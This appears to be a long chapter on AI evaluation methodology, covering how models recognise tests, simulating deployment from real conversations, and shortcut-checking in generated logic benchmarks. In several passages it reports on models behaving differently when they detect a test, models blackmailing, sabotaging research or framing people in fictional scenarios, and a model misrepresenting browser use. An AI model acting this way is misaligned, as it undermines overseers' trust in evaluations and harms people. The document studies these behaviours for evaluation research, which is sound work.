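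Evaluators also invent scenarios to find out how a language model will behave, for example whether it will deceive a user or help with a crime. The target distribution is usually real use, which can look very different from these scenarios. *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026) examined a random sample from WildChat, a public collection of a million conversations from 2023 and 2024. About 67% of the sampled conversations had at most two messages from the user, and 3% consisted of a single greeting. A test scenario may instead contain a file of company emails, a goal, and an opportunity to blackmail the engineer who is about to shut the model down.

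Such differences in length, tone and stakes can change a model's behaviour directly, and they can also reveal that the situation is a test. The resulting error can make measured performance too high or too low. *The Hawthorne Effect in Reasoning Models* notes that models which detect a test may try to pass it, or may comply more readily with harmful requests because doing so seems to have no real consequences.

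Suppose a model misbehaves in 1% of the situations it takes to be tests and 5% of the others. If it recognises 99% of test scenarios and mistakes 5% of real conversations for tests, it will misbehave in about 1% of test scenarios and 4.8% of real conversations. If it instead misbehaved in 5% of the situations it takes to be tests and 1% of the others, the test would make it look about four times worse than it is in real use.

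The recognition rates in this example are close to ones that OpenAI measured. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues collected GPT-5.2's responses to real users and to several standard tests. They asked separate copies of GPT-5.2 whether each transcript came from a test. They also checked the original model's written reasoning for thoughts about how someone might be overseeing or grading it.

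| Source of the transcript | Classified as a test | Reasoning about oversight |
|---|---|---|
| Real conversations | 5.38% | 0.12% |
| Tests for scheming | 99.99% | 61.87% |
| Tests for cheating on tasks | 100% | 76.03% |
| SWE-Bench (coding) | 100% | 29.06% |
| AIME (mathematics) | 99.93% | 1.46% |

The detector seemed to rely mostly on obvious cues, such as exam-style questions or a request to write a file called solution.py. Many of its mistakes on real conversations involved people trying out the model or asking for help with schoolwork.

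*EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) found weaker but still substantial recognition of tests in a more varied collection of 413 test transcripts and 333 real ones. Twelve models distinguished the two with an AUC of 0.76 to 0.89, and the newest model from each of three companies did better than its predecessors. The classification rates in the OpenAI study imply an AUC of at least 0.97, so the result depends heavily on which tests and conversations the evaluator compares.

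A shortcut can inflate even these measurements. When Li and colleagues had six models judge real conversations, all six rated those written by Claude Opus 4.5 as the least test-like. Which model wrote a conversation explained 11.25% of the variation in the ratings. If the real conversations came mainly from one model and the tests from another, a detector could partly succeed by telling the two models apart.

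Asking a model directly whether it is being tested shows what it can recognise, which may be more than it notices unprompted. Counting how often its written reasoning mentions suspicion gives a lower figure. In *SayDo* (2026), a safety test for models that control robots, the reasoning expressed suspicion of being tested in 14% of episodes with hazardous tasks, or 16–17% under two other ways of labelling the same reasoning. Models can also represent the difference between tests and real use without mentioning it. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau, 2026) studied six open models. A simple classifier that read their internal activations distinguished test prompts from real ones with an AUC above 0.7 at the best layer, yet at least 93.9% of each model's responses to an honesty test contained no sign of suspicion.

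Recognising a test can change a model's behaviour, but it doesn't always. OpenAI states that recognition has already influenced the results of some alignment tests, and Heidari and colleagues describe an outside evaluator that declined to assess one leading model because the model mentioned too often that it was being tested. However, *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026) found only a weak link in open models between detecting a test and behaving differently, although it studied the change in behaviour closely in just one model. A high recognition rate is therefore a good reason to doubt a score, but it doesn't show how far off the score is or in which direction.

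### Building tests from real conversations

One way to avoid these cues is to build tests from real conversations. Williams and colleagues took conversations with an earlier model, cut each one off after a randomly chosen user message, and had the new model write the next reply. They then used an automatic grader to look for 20 kinds of misbehaviour. They analysed about 1.3 million conversations from four releases between August 2025 and March 2026.

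The detector classified 5.12% of these simulated conversations as tests, almost the same as the 5.38% for real ones. When the real rate of a kind of misbehaviour changed by a factor of at least 1.5 between releases, the method predicted the direction correctly in 12 of 13 comparisons, while OpenAI's older test did so in 7. The older test also used real prompts, but only ones that had previously led a model to misbehave, so using real prompts isn't enough if they are unrepresentative.

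Predicting the exact rates was harder. For GPT-5.4, the simulation was no more accurate on average than assuming that nothing would change from the previous model. Its worst error was in how often the model used the web browser as a calculator while appearing to search. The simulation predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. Differences between the simulated environment and the real one seem to explain most of the largest errors.

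These differences are hardest to avoid when a model can edit files or contact other systems, because letting an untested model act on live systems could cause the harm that the test is meant to predict. Williams and colleagues instead had another language model simulate the tools' responses. When the simulator could consult the original conversation, the code and records of past tool use, a detector asked to pick the real version from a pair of real and simulated ones was wrong 49.5% of the time, close to the 50% expected from guessing. When the simulator had none of these, the detector was wrong 11.6% of the time.

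Privacy limits which conversations can be included in the target distribution. The main study included only users who allow OpenAI to use their data to improve its models, and it left out business accounts, temporary chats, conversations with attachments and traffic from other companies' software. Its rates apply only to the remaining conversations, and people may use the model differently in the excluded ones.

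Outside evaluators usually can't see private conversations. Sheahan and Carroll tried using about 100,000 conversations from WildChat as a substitute. The predicted rates of misbehaviour were typically within a factor of about three of the real ones, which is good for data two to three years old. The errors were about 37 times larger for the kinds of misbehaviour most closely tied to tool use and long tasks, which WildChat seldom contains.

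A company could publish artificial conversations modelled on its private ones, but this would not remove the conflict with privacy. Kulynych and colleagues explain that if an artificial dataset is guaranteed to yield accurate answers to too many questions about the original, an attacker can use those answers to reconstruct private records. The company would have to choose a few properties to preserve, and an outside evaluator might need different ones.

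### Training on cases like the test

Developers can also inflate a score by making the training data resemble the test. A common way to judge synthetic training data is to imitate an existing benchmark, train a model on the imitation and test it on the benchmark. Davidson and colleagues warn that this can inflate scores, because benchmarks cover their subject incompletely and often contain wrong labels. If a developer keeps adjusting the generator until the score rises, the data may come to fit these flaws, and the model may improve more on the benchmark than on the subject. Davidson and colleagues recommend testing on several recent datasets.

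*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from Anthropic's safety training. Earlier Claude models sometimes blackmailed people, sabotaged research or framed someone for a crime in fictional tests that gave them a reason and an opportunity. The researchers generated thousands of scenarios similar to the tests and trained Claude Sonnet 4 on responses in which the model behaved well. They also tried a dataset less like the tests, in which a user faces an ethical dilemma and the model gives advice.

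| Additional training | Amount of text | Misbehaviour on the three tests |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Similar scenarios with good behaviour | 30 million tokens | 15% |
| Similar scenarios with good behaviour and better reasons for it | 30 million tokens | 3% |
| The same, with more examples | 85 million tokens | 1% |
| Advice to users facing dilemmas | 3 million tokens | 1% |

On these tests, training on the largest set of similar scenarios worked about as well as training on the advice data. On a separate automated audit covering a wider range of behaviour, training on similar scenarios didn't reduce misbehaviour, while the model trained on advice had the best overall result. Someone who saw only the original tests would have thought the two models equally safe.

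In the terms used for accuracy, training on similar scenarios raised $A_{\text{test}}$, but there is little evidence that it raised $A_{\text{target}}$, so most of the apparent improvement was probably inflation. The audit can't measure the inflation exactly, because it uses a different scale and covers only a sample of possible situations. Training against the test also makes it less able to detect the broader problem in later models.

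The advice data worked partly because Claude had rewritten each response to follow Anthropic's constitution, a document describing how Claude should behave. Without that step, misbehaviour was 19%, so the result doesn't show that less similar training data is always better. In a separate experiment, documents about the constitution and stories about well-behaved AIs also helped, reducing blackmail from 65% to 19%, although they weren't written to resemble the tests.

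Training directly on the test distribution can be reasonable when the problem is narrow. Kutasov and colleagues give the example of a specific trick for bypassing a model's safeguards. If the claim is only that the trick no longer works, new examples of it are a fair test.

### Why invented tests are still needed

Real conversations contain few of the situations that worry evaluators most. Williams and colleagues point out that a catastrophic failure that happens once in 10 million conversations would probably not appear in a simulation of one million. Old conversations may also contain nothing that would reveal a danger created by a new ability, such as control of a new tool. An evaluator can instead write a thousand test situations without waiting for one to occur, and nobody gets hurt if the model fails.

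Invented tests may also be good enough for comparing models. Sheahan and Carroll ranked models by how often their replies to WildChat users were flawed, and compared this ranking with published scores from Petri, an Anthropic tool that generates artificial conversations to look for serious misbehaviour. The rank correlation was 0.97 across the 11 models with both scores. Petri may therefore capture how models behave in ordinary use. But Sheahan and Carroll caution that both rankings might mostly reflect common faults, such as following instructions badly, in which case the agreement would be little evidence about rare and dangerous behaviour.

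A failure in an invented scenario shows that the model can behave that way, but the failure rate across a set of such scenarios doesn't predict the rate in real use. Anthropic notes on its Alignment Science blog that how much a failure should change an estimate of the real risk depends on whether a similar situation could plausibly arise and whether the model would behave the same way outside the test. If a model leaks files in 30 of 100 invented emergencies, and one in a million real conversations involves such an emergency, the implied rate is 0.3 leaks per million conversations. That calculation requires an estimate, from outside the test, of how common the emergencies are, and it assumes that the model treats the invented ones as real.

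## Checking a generated test set for shortcuts

Negation counts, a user's past songs and a language model's writing style can all reveal the answers in a generated test. Test builders often don't notice such clues until someone else looks for them, but they can check for them before publishing any scores. The table lists six checks, roughly from least to most effort. The easiest take minutes.

| Check | What it can reveal | What it can miss |
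|---|---|---|
| Train a classifier on simple features, such as length | Clues that someone thought to measure | Clues that nobody measured |
| Give a model only part of the input | Any clue within that part | Clues that depend on how the parts match |
| Test on a second generator | Reliance on anything that differs between the generators | Shortcuts that work on both |
| Test every instance of a small size | Every error at that size | Errors on larger instances |
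| Test nearly identical instances with opposite labels | Answers that ignore the deciding detail | Traces that the editing leaves |
| Search for failures | Errors too rare for a random sample | How often those errors occur |

A clue inflates the score only if it predicts the answer better in the test set than in the target distribution. If longer formulas in the chip company's logs are more often unsatisfiable, a model can rightly use length as a clue, because next year's formulas will probably follow the same pattern.

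### Simple features and partial inputs

In *JustLogic*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) ran both of the easiest checks on their own benchmark. Each question gives a paragraph of premises and a statement, and asks whether the statement is true, false or uncertain given the premises. A program builds the arguments and fills them with unrelated everyday sentences, so general knowledge shouldn't help.

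To confirm this, the JustLogic paper tested GPT-4 without the premises. It got 33.7% right, almost exactly what guessing would give. On LogiQA 2.0, a set of exam questions with four options each, it got 52.1% without the premises. However, a very simple classifier trained on JustLogic's statements, again without the premises, scored 63.2%, which suggests that the statements contain a shortcut the GPT-4 test did not reveal.

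The classifier could learn patterns in the generator's wording from labelled examples, while GPT-4 had only its prior training to draw on. For example, the generator wrapped nearly every true or false statement in a phrase such as "The claim that … holds true", but did so for only 38% of the uncertain statements. A partial-input check therefore needs both a model trained on the generator's output and one that wasn't.

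A second clue came from comparing the statement with the paragraph. True and false statements repeat something from the argument, or its negation, while uncertain statements introduce something new. Chen and colleagues wrote a rule that answers "uncertain" if the statement's content doesn't appear in the paragraph, and otherwise looks for a negation. This rule scored 71.8% without doing any reasoning. When it had access to the generator's internal symbols, it scored 79.6%, which was higher than seven of the ten language models they tested.

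Two classifiers that used the words of both the paragraph and the statement scored only 37.0% and 38.4%, when always answering "uncertain" would give 35.0%. They had more text than the statement-only classifier but did far worse, probably because the paragraph's many random words hid the few phrases that mattered. So one simple classifier's failure to guess the labels is weak evidence that the test has no clues. Trying several sets of features and several parts of the input is a better check.

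Once evaluators know a shortcut, they can estimate how much it helped from the models' existing answers. Chen and colleagues did this by rescoring the models on only the questions where the shortcut gives the wrong answer.

| | All questions | Questions the rule gets wrong |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 88.8% | 83.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 82.0% | 73.8% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 80.9% | 66.2% |
| OpenAI o1 | 72.9% | 68.4% |
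| Llama3-70B | 64.6% | 49.1% |
| People | 73.0% | 77.8% |

GPT-5.5's lead over Llama3-70B grows from 24 points to 34. OpenAI o1 overtakes DeepSeek R1, but o1 answered only 70 questions in all, and its score of 68.4% is probably 13 correct answers out of 19.

The drops in score don't measure reliance on the shortcut exactly. More than four-fifths of the questions that the rule gets wrong have the answer "true" or "false", compared with 65% of the whole test, and every model did best on the uncertain ones. Having fewer uncertain questions would lower the scores even if no model used the shortcut.

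### SimpleLogic: the same problems from two generators

Some clues are too complicated for anyone to name in advance, but a cross-generator test can still expose a model that relies on them. *On the Paradox of Learning to Reason from Data* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2022) gives a good example of how to run one, using logic problems called SimpleLogic. Each problem gives some facts about Alice and some rules, and the model must decide whether another fact follows. A problem has 5 to 30 adjectives, at most four times as many rules as adjectives, and one to three conditions in each rule.

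If each of these problems were equally likely to be sampled, over 99.99% of a uniform sample would have 30 adjectives and 120 rules, the largest numbers allowed. With 30 adjectives there are 122,670 possible rules, so each rule added to the list multiplies the number of possible problems by about that much.

Zhang and colleagues therefore used two other methods. Suppose the adjectives are kind, tall, calm, brave, shy and rude.

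*Rule-first sampling* draws the facts and rules at random and then works out the answers. It might produce the facts "Alice is kind" and "Alice is tall", with these rules:

- If kind, then calm.
- If kind and tall, then brave.
- If shy and kind, then rude.

Applying the rules shows that Alice is also calm and brave, but not that she is shy or rude. The generator then picks an adjective at random for the question. The label is yes if it picks "brave" and no if it picks "rude".

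*Label-first sampling* starts from the answers. It might mark kind, tall, calm and brave as true, and shy and rude as false. It then makes kind and tall the facts and writes rules that fit. Calm and brave each need a rule whose conditions are all true, and no rule may lead from true conditions to shy or rude. The resulting facts and rules could be exactly the same as in the previous problem.

Both methods can produce every problem in SimpleLogic, and the correct answer to a problem is the same whichever method produced it. The methods differ only in how often they produce each kind of problem.

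Zhang and colleagues generated 560,000 problems with each method, split equally across reasoning depths 0 to 6. A problem's depth is the number of steps in the shortest proof or, if the answer is no, how far a search must go before it fails. They trained BERT, a small language model from 2018, on each kind of problem and tested it on both.

| Training | Test | Depth 0 | Depth 2 | Depth 4 | Depth 6 |
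|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule-first | Rule-first | 99.9% | 99.7% | 98.3% | 95.5% |
| Rule-first | Label-first | 99.8% | 99.3% | 90.4% | 57.3% |
| Label-first | Rule-first | 97.3% | 53.0% | 59.5% | 69.2% |
| Label-first | Label-first | 100.0% | 99.9% | 99.7% | 99.0% |

At depth 6, the model trained on rule-first problems scored 38 points lower on label-first ones. The difference averaged only about 10 points across all seven depths, so a single overall score would have hidden most of the failure. For the model trained on label-first problems, the average difference was 33 points.

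The design rules out two other explanations: that label-first problems at depth 6 are too hard for BERT to learn, and that BERT is too small. The model trained on those problems scored 99.0%. Zhang and colleagues also set BERT's parameters by hand so that the first layer reads the problem and each later layer applies the rules once, and this version solves every SimpleLogic problem exactly. A correct setting therefore exists, although training might not be able to find it.

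Training on both kinds of problem didn't fix the failure. The resulting model scored 95.6% at depth 6 on a mixture of the two, but only 55.2% after Zhang and colleagues changed the label-first method slightly so that problems tended to have more alternative proofs. A second generator is therefore a useful test only if the model hasn't trained on its output. The cross-tests on symbolic integration had the same weakness when one model was trained on data from all three generators.

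### What it costs to remove a shortcut

Zhang and colleagues found that the number of rules in a problem helps predict its answer. Adding a rule can make a new conclusion provable but never makes a provable one unprovable, so the answer tends to be yes when a problem has more rules. The answer was yes for 92.7% of rule-first problems with 80 rules.

This follows from the logic itself, and it also appears in label-first and uniform samples, though its strength varies. A cross-generator test can therefore understate how much a model relies on counting the rules, because counting also works to some extent on the second generator's examples.

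To remove the clue, they balanced the answers separately for each number of rules. Suppose that a share p of the problems with a given number of rules are positive. Balancing them means keeping all of the rarer class and an equal number from the other. To end up with as many problems as before, the generator has to produce

$$k = \frac{1}{2\min(p,\,1-p)}$$

times as many. For p = 0.927, k is about 6.8. Simply deleting the surplus would have left 339 of the 2,322 problems with 80 rules, but nearly all of those with 38 rules, so long problems would have become rare.

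Balancing the data required generating 5.6 million problems and keeping a tenth of them, which took 20 hours on a 40-core machine. Even then, the balancing covered only problems with up to 80 rules. Extending it to 110 rules would have required over 100 times the original amount of data.

BERT trained on the balanced problems scored 68.1% on label-first problems at depth 6, up from 57.3%. When Zhang and colleagues balanced the rule-first test, the original model's score fell from 95.5% to 88.3%. They attribute the whole drop to the model's use of the number of rules. This may slightly overstate the effect, because the model trained on balanced problems also lost 2.6 points on the balanced test, which suggests that those problems are a little harder.

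Removing several clues together takes much more computation. The table shows how strongly three clues together predict the answer. Average rule length is the average number of adjectives per rule, counting each fact as a rule of length one.

| Problems with | Positive | Data needed to balance them |
|---|---|---|
| 15 facts | 90.8% | 5.5 times |
| 15 facts and an average rule length of 2.65 to 2.75 | 97.5% | 20.0 times |
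| The same, and 58 rules | 99.1% | 55.6 times |

The last figure is a minimum, since it covers only one combination of values and others may be more lopsided. A training set of 560,000 problems would therefore require generating at least 31 million. Zhang and colleagues conclude that removing all such clues from training data is infeasible, especially since some may be too complex for people to identify.

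A test set is smaller, so balancing it is more realistic. For 10,000 test problems, the same factor means generating at least 556,000, which would take about two hours on their machine. But if a solver needed ten seconds to label each generated problem, labelling them all would take 64 days on a single processor.

Balancing one feature can also unbalance another. Vompa and Tammet (2026), in *The Scaling Properties of Implicit Deductive Reasoning in Transformers*, found this in how SimpleLogic balances depth. SimpleLogic measures the depth of unprovable problems by searching backwards from the question. When most of those problems are worked forwards from the facts, they run out of new conclusions after very few steps, and a model can use this as a clue that they are unprovable. Vompa and Tammet balanced the forward depth instead.

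### Later cross-generator tests

In *Transformers Struggle to Learn to Search* (2024), Saparov and colleagues report a more encouraging result than SimpleLogic's, showing that a model trained on generated problems does not always fail on a second generator. They trained small transformers to find the next step on a path through a network of one-way connections, using three generators. One connected points at random, one arranged them in a star, and the third varied how many steps ahead the model had to look and was designed to make simple tricks useless.

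The model trained on random networks did poorly when it had to look further ahead, because random networks rarely required it. The model trained on carefully designed networks was nearly perfect on all three kinds. But when the training problems required looking at most 12 steps ahead, the model could solve problems that required 13 or 14 steps and no more. Larger networks were also harder to learn, and adding parameters didn't help.

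The right training data also depends on the model. *Transformers Provably Learn Algorithmic Solutions for Graph Connectivity* (2025) shows that a model with L layers can trace connections in a graph up to 3^L steps long, or nine steps with two layers. If too many training examples require tracing longer connections, the model learns a shortcut instead. Giving more weight to examples within this limit improved the model's accuracy on a different kind of graph.

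Recent large language models can do very well on SimpleLogic-style problems without further training. *Causal Reasoning Favors Encoders* (Roy, M and colleagues, 2025) tested several on problems up to 11 steps deep, once with ordinary adjectives and once with meaningless character strings.

| Model | Ordinary adjectives | Meaningless strings |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 100% | 100% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 93% | 65% |
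| GPT-4.1 | 64% | 65% |

GPT-5's result shows that the 2022 failure doesn't apply to all language models. But Roy and colleagues didn't compare rule-first with label-first problems, so their experiment doesn't repeat the original one. Claude's 28-point drop shows that changing only the vocabulary can also be a useful test, since the logic of the problems stays the same.

Training on a generator can still make a small model look as capable as a much larger one. In *How Deep Can LLMs Learn to Reason?* (2026), a 4-billion-parameter model trained on a logic generator solved 40% of that generator's problems at a depth of 28 steps. Of six larger models that hadn't trained on it, only Qwen3.5-397B-A17B scored as high. The paper describes the small model's gains as specific to the generator's distribution, so they don't show that it would match Qwen on other logic problems.

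An evaluator also has to check that the second generator's problems aren't much easier than the first's. *HardCore Generation* (2024) describes this problem in neural networks that generate imitations of industrial SAT formulas. Early versions copied the formulas' general structure, but the results were far easier for conventional solvers to solve. One cause is that a random extra clause can complete a very small set of contradictory clauses, which proves the whole formula unsatisfiable. Comparing a solver's running times on the two sets before testing the model would reveal the difference in difficulty.

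### Every instance of a small size

Testing every small instance, as with the complete set of short query pairs, also shows exactly which clues are present in the space itself.

A miniature version of SimpleLogic with three adjectives has only nine possible rules. They can form 512 different sets, and with seven choices of facts and three possible questions there are 10,752 problems. Counting all of them gives the share with the answer yes:

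| Rules in the problem | Answer is yes |
|---|---|
| 0 | 57% |
| 3 | 81% |
| 6 | 97% |

The table covers every problem with that number of rules, so the pattern does not come from the sampling method. A model can therefore gain accuracy by counting rules even on a complete test. The evaluator can compare the model with the counting rule on the same problems, or measure the model's accuracy separately for each number of rules.

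The method soon becomes impractical as the number of adjectives grows. With four adjectives there are about 16 billion problems. With five, the smallest number SimpleLogic allows, there are more than 10^17 sets of 20 rules alone. A perfect score on the miniature version would also be weak evidence of how well a model handles problems with 30 adjectives.

### Nearly identical pairs with opposite labels

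A model can't use a clue such as length to tell two instances apart if they are almost the same length. *ROBUSTLR* (Sanyal, Liao and Ren, 2022) used this idea to test models trained on logic problems in English. One problem states that Charlie is tall, and that Erin is kind if Charlie is tall. It follows that Erin is kind. If the condition becomes "tall and round", the answer changes to "unknown", because nothing shows that Charlie is round. If it becomes "tall or round", the answer stays the same.

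RoBERTa had an F1 of 1.00 on ordinary held-out problems but 0.47 on sets of such variations. A much larger model, T5-11B, fell from 0.94 to 0.61. Three graduate students who answered a sample of the variations scored 0.88. The models had the most trouble with changes that involved the word "not".

Shortcuts may not explain all of this. Sanyal and colleagues retrained RoBERTa without the "unknown" answers and with equal numbers of true and false statements for every set of rules, so that the number of rules couldn't predict the answer. Its score on the variations rose to 0.83, still well below its score on ordinary problems. They conclude that the model also struggled with the logic itself. That seems likely, but their balancing may not have removed clues in how a statement's wording matches the rules, like the overlap clue in JustLogic.

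Pairing similar problems that have opposite answers can also remove clues more efficiently than deleting data. Vompa and Tammet took rule-first problems and changed each one just enough to reverse its answer. To make a provable statement unprovable, they removed rules or facts and added others to keep the problem about as complex. To make an unprovable statement provable, they added one rule that completed a proof and removed another with the same conclusion. The table shows the correlation between three features and the answer.

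| Feature | Original problems | Edited problems | Both together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of rules | 0.277 | −0.247 | 0.019 |
| Mentions of the adjective in the question | 0.431 | −0.298 | 0.078 |
| Average rule length | 0.082 | −0.131 | −0.021 |

The correlations nearly vanish in the combined set, but largely because those in the two halves cancel out. A model that could tell edited problems from original ones could still use the number of rules to predict the answer, by reversing the relationship between halves. An evaluator should therefore check each half separately and test whether a classifier can learn to recognise the edited problems.

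Vompa and Tammet trained networks on rule-first problems and tested them on label-first ones. Adding the pairs to the training data raised accuracy by about 7 points on average for networks that also learned from step-by-step solutions. It made no clear difference for the others. Removing the obvious clues evidently isn't always enough to make a network learn the logic.

### Searching for hard instances

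In *Hard Instances on Demand*, Fravel, Koutecký and Tsitsei (2026) use a general-purpose optimiser to search for the instances that take a solver longest. For SAT, they represent a formula with 200 variables and 1,000 clauses as a list of 3,000 whole numbers. The optimiser proposes a list, a program turns it into a formula, and solvers run on the formula. The optimiser then uses the running time to choose the next list, so it needs no description of what makes a formula hard.

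A formula's difficulty is defined here as the time taken by the fastest of three solvers. The search found a formula that took 12.0 seconds. The hardest formula from random sampling with the same number of tries took 0.47 seconds, so the search result was 26 times harder. But the search used more computing time than random sampling, because solvers take longer on harder formulas. The comparison also depends on how the random formulas are generated. A single random formula at the satisfiability threshold took 0.94 seconds, which reduces the factor from 26 to 13.

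Fravel and colleagues propose that papers on algorithms report both the usual benchmark results and the hardest instances that a fixed-budget search finds. They recommend trying 20 optimisers briefly and running the best two or three for longer. This takes a few hundred to a few thousand processor hours per problem.

The main limitation is that an instance is hard only relative to the solvers the search targeted. A fourth solver, march, solved the 12-second formula in 0.63 seconds. When the search targeted four solvers including march, the hardest formula it found took each of them at least 1.36 seconds, so targeting several solvers makes the result more general but less extreme.

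The search can also select instances that look hard only because of the random seeds it used. Concorde, a solver for the travelling salesman problem, makes some random choices. It took about 10 seconds to solve one instance with the seeds used in the search, but 1.3 seconds with new ones. Fravel and colleagues therefore recommend measuring the final instances again with new seeds.

Running time isn't a useful search target for a neural network that takes equally long on every input of the same size. The evaluator could instead search for instances that the network gets wrong with the most confidence. Each proposed instance would need a correct label, and 500,000 labels at ten seconds each would take one processor 58 days. The errors found would be real, but the share of proposed instances that the network gets wrong wouldn't estimate its error rate, because the search concentrates on areas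 where it fails.

### Dropping items that a reference model finds easy

Another way to get a hard test is *adversarial filtering*. The test builder generates many items, trains a reference model on some of them, tests it on the rest, and drops the ones it gets right. Repeating this with different splits covers the whole set. The filtering can remove items with clues that nobody has identified, as long as the reference model has learned to use those clues.

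The objection is that the result depends on the reference model. In a hypothetical example, three models are each 80% accurate, and one of them is the reference. Model A shares half of the reference model's errors, perhaps because the two models were trained on similar data, while model B's errors are unrelated to the reference model's.

| | All items | Items left after filtering |
|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 80% | 0% |
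| Model A | 80% | 50% |
| Model B | 80% | 80% |

Filtering makes B look 30 points better than A, although they are equally accurate on the original items. Fravel and colleagues found a similar effect between two scheduling programs. On an instance that the search had made hard for CP-SAT, CP-SAT took 18.2 seconds and CP Optimizer took 0.33, a ratio of 55. On an instance made hard for CP Optimizer, they took 0.78 and 0.54 seconds, a ratio of 1.4.

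Filtering also concentrates labelling errors. Suppose that 2% of the labels on a yes-or-no test are wrong, and the reference model gives the true answer 90% of the time. It disagrees with 10% of the correct labels and 90% of the wrong ones. If filtering keeps only the items where it disagrees with the label, about 16% of them have wrong labels, and a better model is marked wrong when it answers those items correctly.

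It is safer to filter with a simple rule or classifier that can't do the task, as Chen and colleagues did when they rescored the models. This removes items because a known clue gives away the answer, not because a particular model can solve them. It still changes the mix of items, so the report should give scores for both the full and filtered sets, which requires no extra model runs.

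## Estimating and reporting performance on the intended instances

Dropping items changes the mix of a test set, and many test sets have the wrong mix from the start. An evaluator who can't rebuild the test may still be able to correct the score. Suppose a test has 500 easy instances and 500 hard ones, and a model gets 98% of the easy ones and 60% of the hard ones right. Its score is 79%. If nine in ten target instances are hard, its accuracy on the target should be about

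$$0.1 \times 98\% + 0.9 \times 60\% = 63.8\%.$$

The original score was therefore inflated by about 15 percentage points. Calculating this required only a separate score for each group and an estimate of how common each group is in the target, without any new test items.

### Weighting the test items

The calculation gives each hard item a weight of 0.9/0.5 = 1.8 and each easy item a weight of 0.1/0.5 = 0.2. *Importance weighting* is the general version. If $p_{\text{test}}(x)$ and $p_{\text{target}}(x)$ are the probabilities of drawing instance x from the two distributions, the estimate is

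$$\hat A_{\text{target}}(f) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} w(x_i)\,\mathbf{1}[f(x_i)=y_i], \qquad w(x)=\frac{p_{\text{target}}(x)}{p_{\text{test}}(x)}.$$

*Prediction-Powered Inference* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2023) gives two conditions for using such weights. The test distribution must be able to produce every kind of instance in the target distribution, and the evaluator must know the ratio w. An instance must also have the same label in both distributions, which is true of logic problems with correct labels.

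Weighting can't account for instances that the generator never makes, because there are no results to weight. The evaluator can only give a range for the model's performance, as with formulas that a solver can't settle.

The exact ratio is rarely available either, since nobody can say how likely a particular formula is to turn up next year. Evaluators usually estimate it, for example by sorting instances into groups and comparing the groups' sizes in each distribution. *A Semiparametric Efficient Approach To Label Shift Estimation and Quantification* (2022) points out that this requires instances from both distributions but no labels. The chip company could count the small and large formulas in its logs without solving any of them. But errors in the counts carry over to the score. If 80% of the target were hard instead of 90%, the model's accuracy would be 67.6%.

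Class shares are harder to count because they depend on the labels, but a classifier's own answers can help. If it has a recall of R and a false positive rate of F, and it flags a share s of the target instances, the prevalence is

$$\pi = \frac{s-F}{R-F}.$$

If a classifier has a recall of 95% and a false positive rate of 5%, and it flags 14% of instances, the prevalence is 10%. This calculation works only if both rates are the same on the target data as on the test data. Angelopoulos and colleagues used a related method to count plankton in images from 2014. Their labelled images came from 2013, when plankton made up a different share of the images. Their interval contained the true number, while the classifier's uncorrected count was wrong.

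Weighting corrects only for the features that define the groups. In the invented example of short and long instances, a model that used only length scored 85% on generated data and 50% on the target. Weighting by length alone gives 85.4%, which is no better, because the proportions of short and long instances were not the main problem. Weighting by length and label together gives the correct 50%, but it requires some labelled target instances to establish how length and label are related in the target.

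### How much precision weighting costs

A weighted score is less precise because the heavily weighted items count for most of it. The usual rule of thumb for the *effective sample size* is

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{\left(\sum_i w_i\right)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2} = \frac{1000^2}{500\times 1.8^2 + 500\times 0.2^2} \approx 610.$$

The 1,000 test items therefore give about as precise an estimate as 610 items drawn directly from the target. The 95% margin of error is 3.9 points, compared with 3.0 for 1,000 items from the target.

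The loss can be far worse. If a group makes up 1% of the test but half of the target, 1,000 weighted test items give an estimate about as precise as 40 items drawn from the target. Weighting on several features at once multiplies the losses. With ten independent features, each evenly split in the test and split nine to one in the target, 1,000 items are equivalent to about seven. *Stratified Learning* (2021) warns that variance rises sharply as features are added, so a few broad groups are usually better than many narrow ones.

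One compromise is to raise the weights to a power between 0 and 1, which *Handling covariate shift by model averaging* (2026) discusses for prediction. In the example, a power of 0.5 increases the effective sample size to 800 but gives a score of 69.5%, nearly six points too high. For a published score, using the full weights and accepting a wider margin of error seems better.

### Sampling more heavily from rare or difficult groups

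Before labelling the test, an evaluator can choose how many items to draw from each group, which is called *stratified sampling*. Suppose only 5% of target instances are hard, and the model's accuracy is still 98% on easy instances and 60% on hard ones. The model then gets 96.1% of the target right. The table shows the standard errors for three ways of choosing 1,000 items, after weighting the results to match the target's proportions.

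| Hard items in the test | Standard error, whole target | Standard error, hard instances |
|---|---|---|
| 50, as in the target | 0.55 points | 6.9 points |
| 156 | 0.50 points | 3.9 points |
| 500 | 0.60 points | 2.2 points |

The middle row is the best split for estimating the overall score. It samples each group in proportion to $\pi_g\sqrt{A_g(1-A_g)}$, where $\pi_g$ is the group's share of the target and $A_g$ is the model's accuracy on it. A small pilot can supply rough values. The even split is slightly worse for the overall score but gives a much better estimate of accuracy on hard instances, so it may still be the better test. However, its unweighted average would be 79%, which would understate the model's overall accuracy by 17 points.

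*Active testing* chooses which items to label in order to estimate a model's average error from few labels without bias, as Hoang Thanh, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) explain in *Using Synthetic Data to estimate the True Error*. An evaluator might label more of the items on which the model seems unsure, then weight each result by the inverse of its chance of selection. This works only if every item has some chance of being selected. Adversarial filtering excludes the items that the reference model gets right, so no later correction can account for them.

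### A few trusted labels and many cheap ones

Sometimes instances are plentiful and only labels are scarce. A company may have thousands of real answers from a language model but enough money for experts to check only a few hundred. *Prediction-powered inference* uses a cheap grader, such as another language model, on all the answers and uses the experts' grades to correct its bias. Let g be 1 if the cheap grader marks an answer correct, and c be 1 if the experts do. With N answers that only the cheap grader has marked and n that both have marked, the estimate is

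$$\hat A = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} g(\tilde x_j) - \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big[g(x_i)-c(x_i)\big].$$

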